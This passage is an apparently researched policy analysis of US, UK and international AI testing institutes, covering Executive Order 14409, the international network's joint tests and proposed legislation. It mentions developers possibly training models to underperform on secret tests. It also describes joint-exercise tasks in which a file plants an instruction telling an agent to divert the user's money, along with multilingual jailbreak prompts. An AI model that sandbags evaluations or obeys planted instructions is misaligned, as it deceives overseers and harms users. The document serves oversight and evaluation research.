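The White House was already considering other testers when the center announced its three new agreements. Axios had reported a day earlier that the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments.

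On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order put three departments in charge of testing advanced models for cyber abilities: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and several White House officials, but the order does not mention the center.

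The three departments had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in a cyberattack. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The order lists the officials the director should consult, none of whom is from the Commerce Department.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. This early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure, for example, strengthen their defences. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or approval before release.

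The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which can be much later. If a developer plans to give a model to selected hospitals and banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could start testing on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The order sets no minimum period of access.

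A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary AI safety tests were final, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would receive the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

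Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, because developers who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and attackers could learn which skills to look for. This does not explain why the rules for taking part are also secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

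The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outsider has the job of catching mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The deciding agencies would keep the final say.

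### Did the institute lose what the state gained?

The US government gained access to models in the summer of 2026. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Both companies cooperated before the framework was ready.

The center's formal position weakened. It had been the main government office for testing models, and the order gave the most sensitive part of that work to departments with larger budgets and more political weight. The voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed in September did little to strengthen the center's position. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to verify them, an independent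 outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. In that account, the center has no assigned role in any layer, although a company might be able to choose it as the outside evaluator.

But the order did not cancel the center's own agreements, and the order's classified tests cover only cyber abilities. The center can still examine models for biological and chemical risks without the NSA leading the work. Reuters reported in October that the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but did not say what the role is. The NSA may well rely on the center's testers, who have done more of this work with companies than most other officials.

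The reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House could reduce the center's influence, since its remaining staff would have to work without them. The order reduced the center's formal authority, but its effect on day-to-day influence is uncertain while the government keeps the division of labour secret.

### Findings that changed a product or a policy

The clearest cases of influence on companies are product fixes. CyberScoop, citing OpenAI, reports that in 2025 the US center found two previously unknown vulnerabilities while testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same year that it had restructured its safeguards because of the two institutes' attacks on them.

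Both accounts come from the companies, which like to appear responsive. They are still credible because they describe specific flaws that were unflattering to admit. Fixing those flaws also cost little and protected the companies' customers, whereas delaying a release loses revenue and may help a competitor.

On 9 June 2026, the head of the UK institute's attack-testing team announced "substantial progress" towards a general method for defeating the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic kept the model available. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop the company from distributing Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, to anyone outside the United States or to foreigners inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said this forced it to disable both models for everyone, according to Fortune (2026).

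SiliconANGLE (2026) could not establish a connection between the British finding and the department's action, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the department was reacting to research by Amazon. The meaning of that research was disputed. A cybersecurity executive who had seen it told Fortune that it was not aimed at offensive uses.

An expert testing body inside the same department should be well placed to settle such a question. By Anthropic's account, the center tested its safeguards and judged them favourably, but it is unclear how much this affected the outcome. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

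The episode also showed that the UK institute's access to American models depends on the US government's tolerance as well as the companies' goodwill. On its face, the American order applied to testers in London as much as to anyone else abroad. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under Order 14409, and that the British government had not replied to its questions. The institute was still testing OpenAI's latest models in December, so any loss of access had not lasted.

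The British institute has the better record of being listened to inside government. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said its evaluation of Claude Mythos had attracted interest from other countries. She spoke of working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The evaluation gave her something to offer them, though she may have wanted such partnerships anyway.

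Burnham's response to the institute's letter in November is stronger evidence that closeness to government brings influence. The institute had by then moved to his own Cabinet Office, and he took up its warning within days. So far, however, the letter has changed what the prime minister asks of other countries more than what British law requires of companies.

The American center has a more modest route into policy through government purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum between the center and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Under the memorandum, the center supports AI evaluation during procurement. If buyers follow its advice, a developer whose AI does poorly in an evaluation could lose sales even without regulation.

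None of these cases shows that an institute's finding delayed or stopped a release. This could have happened without the public knowing, because testing before release is confidential and a company might postpone a launch without giving the reason.

### What a right to inspect would add

A bank cannot decline an inspection. American law requires a full on-site examination of most banks at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners can see the bank's records and question its staff without offering anything in return, and an unfavourable result does not put the next visit at risk.

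A testing body can have a right to see models without being independent of ministers. The Comptroller's office is part of the Treasury, yet it can examine any national bank. Congress could give a testing body inside the Commerce Department a similar right to see models. The EU AI Office already has such a right, although it is part of the European Commission.

| Arrangement | What the public body can see | How long it lasts | Who can end or refuse it |
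|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (2024, later renegotiated) | Major new models before and after release | No end date announced | Presumably either side |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | Models before and after release, with tests in classified settings | No end date announced | No exit terms announced, but participation is voluntary |
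| Framework under Order 14409 (August 2026) | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them | Until a president changes the order | Any developer can decline |
| US bank examinations | A bank's records, systems and staff | Repeats every 12 or 18 months | Only Congress can end it |
| EU AI Office | Documents, and models for evaluation | As long as the AI Act provides for it | Only EU legislators can end it |

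Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings secret, but they can order a bank to correct what an examiner finds, so their secrecy is not a close precedent for the center's silence about American models. A testing institute must persuade the company, persuade its own minister or tell the public. If its superiors stop it from publishing, both remaining methods need the agreement of someone with an interest in the result.

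Voluntary access has some advantages over a legal right to access. Developers have given the institutes models with safeguards removed, sometimes well before release, and have let them work alongside company engineers. A company that provides only what the law requires might do less. The EU's rules apply to models that developers put on the European market, so they may not guarantee access to models still in development.

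A legal right of access helps when a company expects a bad result or does not want to take part. Meta signed the September accord but was not among the five companies in NIST's 2024 and May 2026 announcements. A large bank could not avoid supervision in this way.

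## Did the international network survive the change in US policy?

The institutes' promises to one another are voluntary, like the companies' promises to the institutes. Ten members launched the network in November 2024 with the United States as its first chair, and the same ten were still members in July 2026. But there is no record of the US institute helping to run the network's joint tests since Donald Trump returned to office. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, and the announcement left out their earlier aim of reducing harm. They still share an interest in how to measure what AI systems can do.

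### What the members promised

The plan for a network dates from an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They described the network as a "shared ambition" and expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" sharing information about models' abilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating tests together.

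Six months later, in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having been part of the Seoul agreement. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, describes Germany and Italy, which were part of that agreement, as potential members at that stage, but neither joined in its own right.

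The members said they aimed to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and to suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". They planned to cooperate on research, testing, shared ways to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. All four plans contain the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

Neither text creates a secretariat or a budget, sets a deadline, or assigns anyone to check what members do. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), members would discuss the network's governance and the timing of its meetings later. The fact sheet also announced more than $11 million, but governments, charities and an industry-backed fund had each pledged this money for research on AI-generated content. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration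 dismantled in 2025.

### Meetings after January 2025

A week after the launch, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether concerns about the US institute's future could hamper cooperation. But the members kept meeting, usually alongside a research conference or summit that many of their specialists had reason to attend anyway.

| Date | Place and occasion | US role | Main result |
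|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco, first meeting | Host and chair | Mission statement; first joint exercise |
| February 2025 | Paris, AI Action Summit | Not among the leaders of the exercise | Second joint exercise |
| July 2025 | Vancouver, International Conference on Machine Learning | Attended | Third joint exercise; research agenda on AI-generated content |
| December 2025 | San Diego, NeurIPS conference | Host | New name; UK becomes coordinator |
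| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | Planned to take part | List of agreed practices, published just before the summit |
| July 2026 | Seoul, International Conference on Machine Learning | Still a member; no published list of attendees | First best-practice document |

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine members at the Vancouver meeting, all except Kenya. Its photograph of the representatives includes Mark Latonero, whom Biden's Commerce Secretary had put in charge of the US institute's international work, so the American delegation kept some continuity despite the changes at the institute.

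The members planned to use the Indian summit to compare what they had learned and agree on priorities for the next phase. When the UK institute described the network's work that July, it referred to questions left over from San Diego and mentioned no decision made in India.

### The three joint exercises

All three exercises were mainly about how to test AI, and the members treated the scores as secondary. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers and the US institute 96.4%, although both had used the same worked examples in their prompts. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that their software differed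 in how it extracted the answers and how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, largely because the Americans had put more work into their prompts. So two governments could reach different conclusions about the same model because of choices neither would think to mention. Institutes therefore have good reason to agree on methods, whatever their governments think about AI risk.

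Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which the network presented in Paris on 11 and 12 February. The main part of the exercise tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or tried to trick the model into ignoring its rules, while others were harmless.

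Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages, though generally within 10 to 15% of the English results. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the members divided the work, reports that the two disagreed most often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases. Someone who relied only on the automatic grades would have misjudged the models more in some languages than in others.

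The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of task in which an agent opens a file for its user and finds a planted instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The agent fails if it follows any part of that instruction or refuses to do the user's original, harmless task.

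Singapore tested two agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports a pass rate of only about 40% in English. The better agent's highest rate in any language was about 57% and the other's about 35%, whereas some results in the previous exercise had reached 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that safeguards built for conversation protect less well when a model can act. AI judges were also less reliable here, disagreeing with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases.

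The UK led the other part, on hacking, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also describes the Office's role. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities.

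The US role shrank from one exercise to the next. Adan and colleagues recorded each member's work from the published reports. The US institute helped lead the first exercise and ran its test of fourteen languages. In the second, its only recorded contribution was input on the cybersecurity analysis, and in the third it had no recorded role. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so a missing entry does not prove that a member did nothing. But all nine other members have a recorded role in the third exercise, so an oversight is unlikely.

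The network published three exercises in eight months but had published no more by October 2026, fifteen months after the third. The American withdrawal cannot fully explain this, because the other members had completed the largest exercise without the United States.

### How the network lost the word "safety"

The renaming followed the San Diego meeting in December 2025, which the US institute hosted. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, British ministers announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom's role as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted the omission of "safety". The British announcement does not identify who proposed the change. American pressure is a plausible cause,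 but the British institute had dropped "safety" from its name four months before the American one did.

The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page still listed the 2024 mission statement in July 2026, under the network's old name. The closest thing to a new mission text is the British announcement, but that is one member's press release, not a statement whose wording all ten members agreed on.

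| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | British announcement, December 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement methods | "Common best practices" for testing | "Internationally recognised approaches" to measuring abilities | Kept, now the main purpose |
| Reducing harm | Stated aim | No mention | Dropped |
| Risks and ways to reduce them | Common technical understanding of both | No mention | Dropped |
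| Joint tests | A possible activity | No mention | Unclear |
| Countries at all levels of development | Active engagement | No mention | Unclear |
| Benefits of AI | Sharing them worldwide | Trust, adoption, jobs and business growth | Kept, more commercial |

Apart from the network's old name, the announcement does not contain the word "safety", and "risk" and "harm" do not appear at all.

The members' later work shows a similar change. In San Francisco they had agreed on six qualities that an assessment of AI risks should have, including transparency and reproducibility. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement about evaluations in general, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, and state how uncertain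 the results are. But the members left open whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm. Some participants had pointed out that not every test measures a risk.

Individual members still study harm. Three published papers with the network's July 2026 guidance. Singapore's covers how to identify the relevant risks when testing a whole AI system, and Canada's discusses when evaluators should withhold details that could help someone misuse chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Shared methods also serve the older aim, because a government has to measure a dangerous ability before deciding what to do about it. The members no longer have a shared reason for measuring, but the 2024 statement never required any of them to act on a bad result.

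### The American role in 2026

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the US government's reasons for staying. The American institute takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and planned to "advocate for U.S. interests" in later discussions, including those in India. These aims come from the institute's new mandate, not from the network's founding texts. NIST also credits the institute, under its 2026 name, with founding the network, so the Trump administration was willing to claim a project its predecessor had started.

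The United States also influenced what the network wrote. NIST said the points agreed in San Diego reflected many of its institute's efforts, including draft guidance on automated tests. The network's first best-practice document, completed in July, builds on existing guides, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for evaluators outside the company that made a model, and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep records. The United States had thus moved from running shared tests to supplying much of the basis for shared guidance, which takes less staff time and may keep American methods in use abroad for longer.

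No member left or joined between the launch and July 2026. Members did not need to have an institute. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to set one up in the first half of 2026, more than a year after Australia became a founding member.

After the Seoul meeting, the members planned further guidance, especially on testing AI agents. It is unclear whether the international standards that Andy Burnham promised in November 2026 will go through the network.

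### Why the network survived

There are several possible explanations for why the network still exists, and they lead to different predictions about which of its activities will continue and what would end them.

| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part costs little | Members keep the cheap activities and give up those that need many staff | The US hosted a meeting and contributed guidance, but left the joint tests |
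| The work is technical | Work on methods continues under any government, while disputed aims disappear | Guidance on methods continued and the aim of reducing harm was dropped |
| Britain leads | Activity depends on British effort and would fall without it | The UK helped lead every exercise and became coordinator; it has not yet stepped back |
| Members have ties in pairs | The closest cooperation happens in pairs and could continue without the network | The US and UK tested a Chinese model together; Australia and Canada made their own agreement |
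| The promises are too thin to break | Members have no reason to leave, even if they do very little | The US left the joint tests without breaking any promise |

The joint exercises help distinguish between the first two explanations. They were the network's most technical work, so if technical content were enough to protect cooperation, the United States should have stayed in them. The other explanation, that cooperation lasts when it requires few resources, accounts better for the US withdrawal, since the first exercise had required weekly meetings and shared debugging, and the US institute had about $10 million a year. Turmoil at the institute may also have mattered. Elizabeth Kelly left as director six days before the network presented the second exercise, and the institute had no permanent director during the third.

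Technical content better explains which subjects the members kept in common. Their work on AI-generated content also shows how they handled disagreement. The subject disappeared from the US institute's list of tasks in June 2025, but a month later the network published a research agenda on it, led by Australia and Canada. The other members could therefore continue work that the United States had abandoned, and the United States had no need to leave the network in protest.

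In 2024 CFG expected the United Kingdom to lead the network if American politics weakened the US institute, and this is largely what happened. Singapore also helped to lead all three exercises, and Adan and colleagues found that only these two members ran models in every one. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. The network's capacity for joint testing therefore depends heavily on the British and Singaporean governments, and the British government has twice changed its institute's name or department since the network began.

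The United States lost little by leaving the group exercises because it could still work directly with the most experienced foreign institute, as it did on Kimi K3 in July 2026. Such ties between pairs of members do not explain why it stayed in the ten-member group.

The members had promised so little that none had much reason to leave, but this does not explain why they kept working together. They had no obligations and could have stopped meeting, yet they produced a guidance document. NIST's account suggests that the work also continued because the network helps the United States spread its own methods. Ethan Kapstein likewise gave the largest power's interests a central role in his explanation of the first Basel capital standard. If this is right, the United States will stay as long as the guidance follows American practice, and will resist or leave if other members propose restricting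 American companies. The July document does not test this prediction, because it is for outside evaluators.

The United States most likely stayed in the network because membership involved few promises and low costs, and because British and Singaporean work and its own interest in standards gave it some reason to remain. Legal independence played no visible part, since ministers had redirected both the British and the American institutes during the same year.

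### Comparison with the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee's permanent secretariat does not belong to any one government, so its staff can prepare papers and keep the work going when a member loses interest. The network instead relies on one of its members, the UK institute, to coordinate it. If British ministers gave the institute other priorities, another member would have to take over the organising as well as the technical work.

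The Committee usually meets about four times a year, while the network times its meetings to coincide with conferences and summits. A fixed schedule makes absences easier to notice and gives officials a regular chance to ask colleagues about missed commitments.

The two bodies differ most in how they treat a member that falls short. The Committee published the EU's poor grade for Basel III, and the European Commission felt obliged to answer it. When the United States dropped out of the joint exercises, the network published no assessment of the change, and readers could discover the withdrawal only by comparing lists of contributors. Published grades make a retreat public, though they do not force a government to comply, as the EU's derivatives exemption showed.

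It would currently be hard to judge whether members follow the network's rules. In February 2026 the members agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from its published description. That July, the American and British institutes compared Kimi K3 with American models they did not name, so an outsider could not repeat the comparison. But the members had also left open how much information evaluators should share, so this was not clearly a breach. A reviewer would need a more precise rule, such as a list of details that every report must include and the permitted reasons for leaving one out.

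The Basel Committee started work in the mid-1970s but began reviewing national rules only in 2012. The AI network is two years old, so its lack of grades is not a sign of failure. However, its members have already faced a sharp change of policy by the most powerful government among them, with no secretariat to help them through it.

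## Would a statute make an institute last?

Most members of the network set up their institutes without passing a law, which made it easy for British ministers and American officials to rename and redirect theirs. South Korea and the EU have written theirs into law, and the British government and members of the US Congress have proposed to do the same. A statute makes an institute harder to close and its name and tasks harder to change. But the main American bill, which a House committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would leave the institute's director, publications and budget almost as exposed to political pressure as they are now.

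### Four kinds of legal footing

| Legal footing | How a government undoes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A minister's decision | The minister or a successor makes a new decision | The UK institute |
| A presidential order | A later president signs a new order | The testing tasks Biden gave NIST in 2023 |
| A statute that names the body | The legislature passes a new act | South Korea's institute |
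| A statute that also protects the body's head, budget and judgement | The legislature passes a new act; until then, courts can block unlawful dismissals and orders | The Federal Reserve |

A presidential order binds ministers while it is in force, but it is only slightly firmer than a minister's decision, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order.

A statute helps mainly by increasing the number of people who must agree to a change. Repealing an American statute requires a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. A British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any act within a year or so, so the same text would protect an institute less in Britain than in the United States. In the EU, the Commission must propose the repeal, and the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments must accept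 it.

A statute also protects only what it covers. If an act creates an institute but has no rules about its director, the minister can still choose and dismiss the director freely.

### Where the institutes stand

The British and American institutes both rest on ministers' decisions, although the American one draws on powers that Congress gave its host, NIST. Canada's industry minister likewise launched that country's institute in November 2024 as part of the industry department, with C$50 million over five years.

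Singapore's government designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national institute in May 2024. A university may give researchers more distance from ministers than a government department would, but the government could designate another centre without legislation.

Japan's institute has a weaker legal basis than the agency that hosts it. A statute governs the Information-technology Promotion Agency, but the government placed the institute there by its own decision. The AI law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister but did not mention the institute.

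South Korea went further by naming an AI safety research institute in its AI Basic Act, which was passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. The act lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. But it provides only that the science minister "may" operate such an institute. It also allows the government to contribute to the institute's costs but sets no amount. So a minister could close the institute without clearly breaking the law.

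The EU did almost the opposite, protecting the tasks better than the organisation. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside the department that handles digital policy. The AI Act then gave the Commission the power to supervise general-purpose AI models and required it to entrust this work to the Office. But the act defines a reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, which also keeps its power to organise its own staff. The Commission could therefore merge the Office into another unit, but it could not lawfully stop supervising these models. In 2023 the European Parliament had asked for the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final law did not include this.

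None of these bodies has a statute that protects its head from dismissal, guarantees its budget and forbids ministers to influence its findings.

### Did firmer footing help in 2025 and 2026?

| Body | Political change | Name and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | New governing party in July 2024; new prime minister in 2026 | Renamed; work on bias dropped; moved to the Cabinet Office |
| US institute | New president and party in January 2025 | Renamed twice; new list of tasks |
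| Canada | New prime minister in March 2025, same party | Kept its name |
| Singapore | Election in May 2025, same party | Kept its name |
| Japan | New prime minister in October 2025, same main party | Kept its name |
| South Korea | New president from the opposition in June 2025 | Kept its name; gained a statutory list of tasks |
| EU AI Office | None; the current Commission took office in December 2024 | Kept its name; enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

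The British and American institutes changed most and had no statute, but neither did those in Canada, Singapore and Japan, which kept their names. The renamings match changes of governing party more closely than legal status. The governing party changed in Britain, the United States and South Korea, and only South Korea's institute kept its name afterwards.

South Korea is therefore the most interesting case, but it is weak evidence that statutes make institutes last. The AI Basic Act was not yet in force when Lee Jae-myung became president. His party had voted for the act while holding a majority in parliament, so his government had its own reasons to keep the institute. Adam Posen raised the same doubt about central bank independence laws.

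These bodies' funding is harder to compare because most of them depend on a host's budget. Neither the Korean nor the EU legislation guarantees a specific amount. The US institute received the same appropriation under both presidents, even though it had no statute.

Older American agencies show better what a statute can and cannot do. Congress made USAID, the foreign aid agency, an independent body by law in 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled it within months, without a new act of Congress, by dismissing staff, cancelling programmes and transferring what remained to the State Department. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had stronger protection because its money comes from the Federal Reserve rather than annual votes in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop almost all work and declined the next payment. Employees' unions and others sued, and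 judges delayed mass dismissals for months. The statutes gave opponents of the cuts a legal case and some time, but did not keep either agency working normally.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund and oversee but do not run from day to day.

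The government did not introduce the bill in 2025. By that summer ministers were planning a broader one for a later session of Parliament, which would also cover copyright. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced his own bill to create an AI authority in March 2025, but bills from individual members seldom pass without the government's help. By December 2026 Parliament had still not passed an act on the institute.

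As a result, Andy Burnham could move the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 without asking Parliament. A statute might not have made much difference to that move, because British prime ministers can usually transfer legal responsibilities between departments with a short order. A statute would have mattered more if he had wanted to close the institute or end its research on loss of control.

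Britain already has a model for stronger protection. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, has its own act, passed in 2022. Ministers may dissolve the agency by regulation, but not until ten years after the act passed. This protects the agency for longer than any single parliament can last, unless Parliament changes the act.

### The American bills

Members of Congress have tried to put the US institute into law since 2024. A House committee approved a bill for such a center on 11 September 2024 (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed the bill, but it went no further before that Congress ended.

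Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a new version, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June, after accepting three Democratic amendments. These added standards for AI agents, research on explaining and interpreting what models do, and the study of AI that conducts AI research autonomously.

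The 2024 version of the bill was meant to secure American leadership in evaluating "the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. According to FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the purpose of the new version is leadership in research, development and evaluation of AI systems, with no mention of those three qualities. A statute would therefore protect the mandate of 2025 and 2026 more than the 2023 one, and a later government that wanted to restore the older aims would have to work around it or amend it.

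Other bills would give the center a different legal form. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from two Republicans and two Democrats, would place it in NIST to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. It would restore work on labelling AI-generated content, which the Commerce Department dropped from the center's list in 2025. Its section on the center gives the center's powers to the director of NIST and does not provide for a separate director, a term of office or any funding. But it would allow only the company and the center to see material that the company marks as confidential, which on its face would keep it from White House offices.

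In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from Trahan's office, the bill would put the center in the Commerce Department under a director chosen by the Secretary. It would also override many state AI laws, a much more contentious proposal than the center itself, so the center's future would depend on that argument.

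Obernolte's next text would go beyond voluntary testing. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, would let an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set binding minimum requirements for how large developers manage catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary would also license private organisations to assess the very largest developers, and these organisations would have to prove their independence from the AI industry. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the definition of the post includes no term or limit on dismissal. The rules might outlast the official who wrote them, because they would have to go through public notice and comment, the procedure that slowed the rewriting of the Basel rules.

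The June vote had not led to a law by early December, and FYI lists the committee's approval as the latest action on the bill. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. His opposition does not necessarily apply to this bill, which gives the center no regulatory power, but the bill still competes with regulatory bills for Congress's time.

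Sixteen days after the November elections, 26 members of the House announced a caucus to promote bipartisan laws on AI safety. Seven were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). George Whitesides, one of the chairs, had written the amendment on autonomous AI research. The caucus has little time to help this bill, which lapses when Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it and repeat the committee vote.

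The defence bill offers a faster route, because Congress passes one every year and members attach other measures to it. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had passed as part of these bills.

### What the House bill would and would not protect

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went to the committee, is firmer than South Korea's law in one respect, since the Commerce Secretary "shall" establish the center within 60 days. The director would be legally required to evaluate advanced systems from American developers and foreign adversaries. But companies would still choose whether to sign testing agreements, and officials would have 180 days to define which systems the center covers.

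Comparing the bill with what happened to the center in 2025 and 2026 shows how much it would change.

| Event | What the bill would have done |
|---|---|
| Two changes of name | Fixed the legal name, though officials could have used another in public |
| New list of tasks, June 2025 | Let the Secretary add or favour tasks, but not drop those in the statute |
| Removal of Collin Burns, April 2026 | Nothing |
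| Reported pause in public reports, June 2026 | Given the director the choice to publish, but no protection for making it |
| Order giving security agencies the lead in cyber testing, June 2026 | Guaranteed the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy |
| Informal reporting to a White House office, autumn 2026 | Nothing |

A statute would limit renaming, but only modestly. In September 2025 Trump approved "Department of War" as an additional title for the Department of Defense. Only Congress can change the department's legal name, but officials have used the new title ever since. The bill would give the center its fourth name since 2023, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although the bill's entry for the table of contents still uses "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

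The bill's only condition for the director is suitable experience. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". A Secretary could appoint one but could also dismiss them at any time, because the bill sets no fixed term, lists no grounds for dismissal and does not require the Secretary to give Congress reasons.

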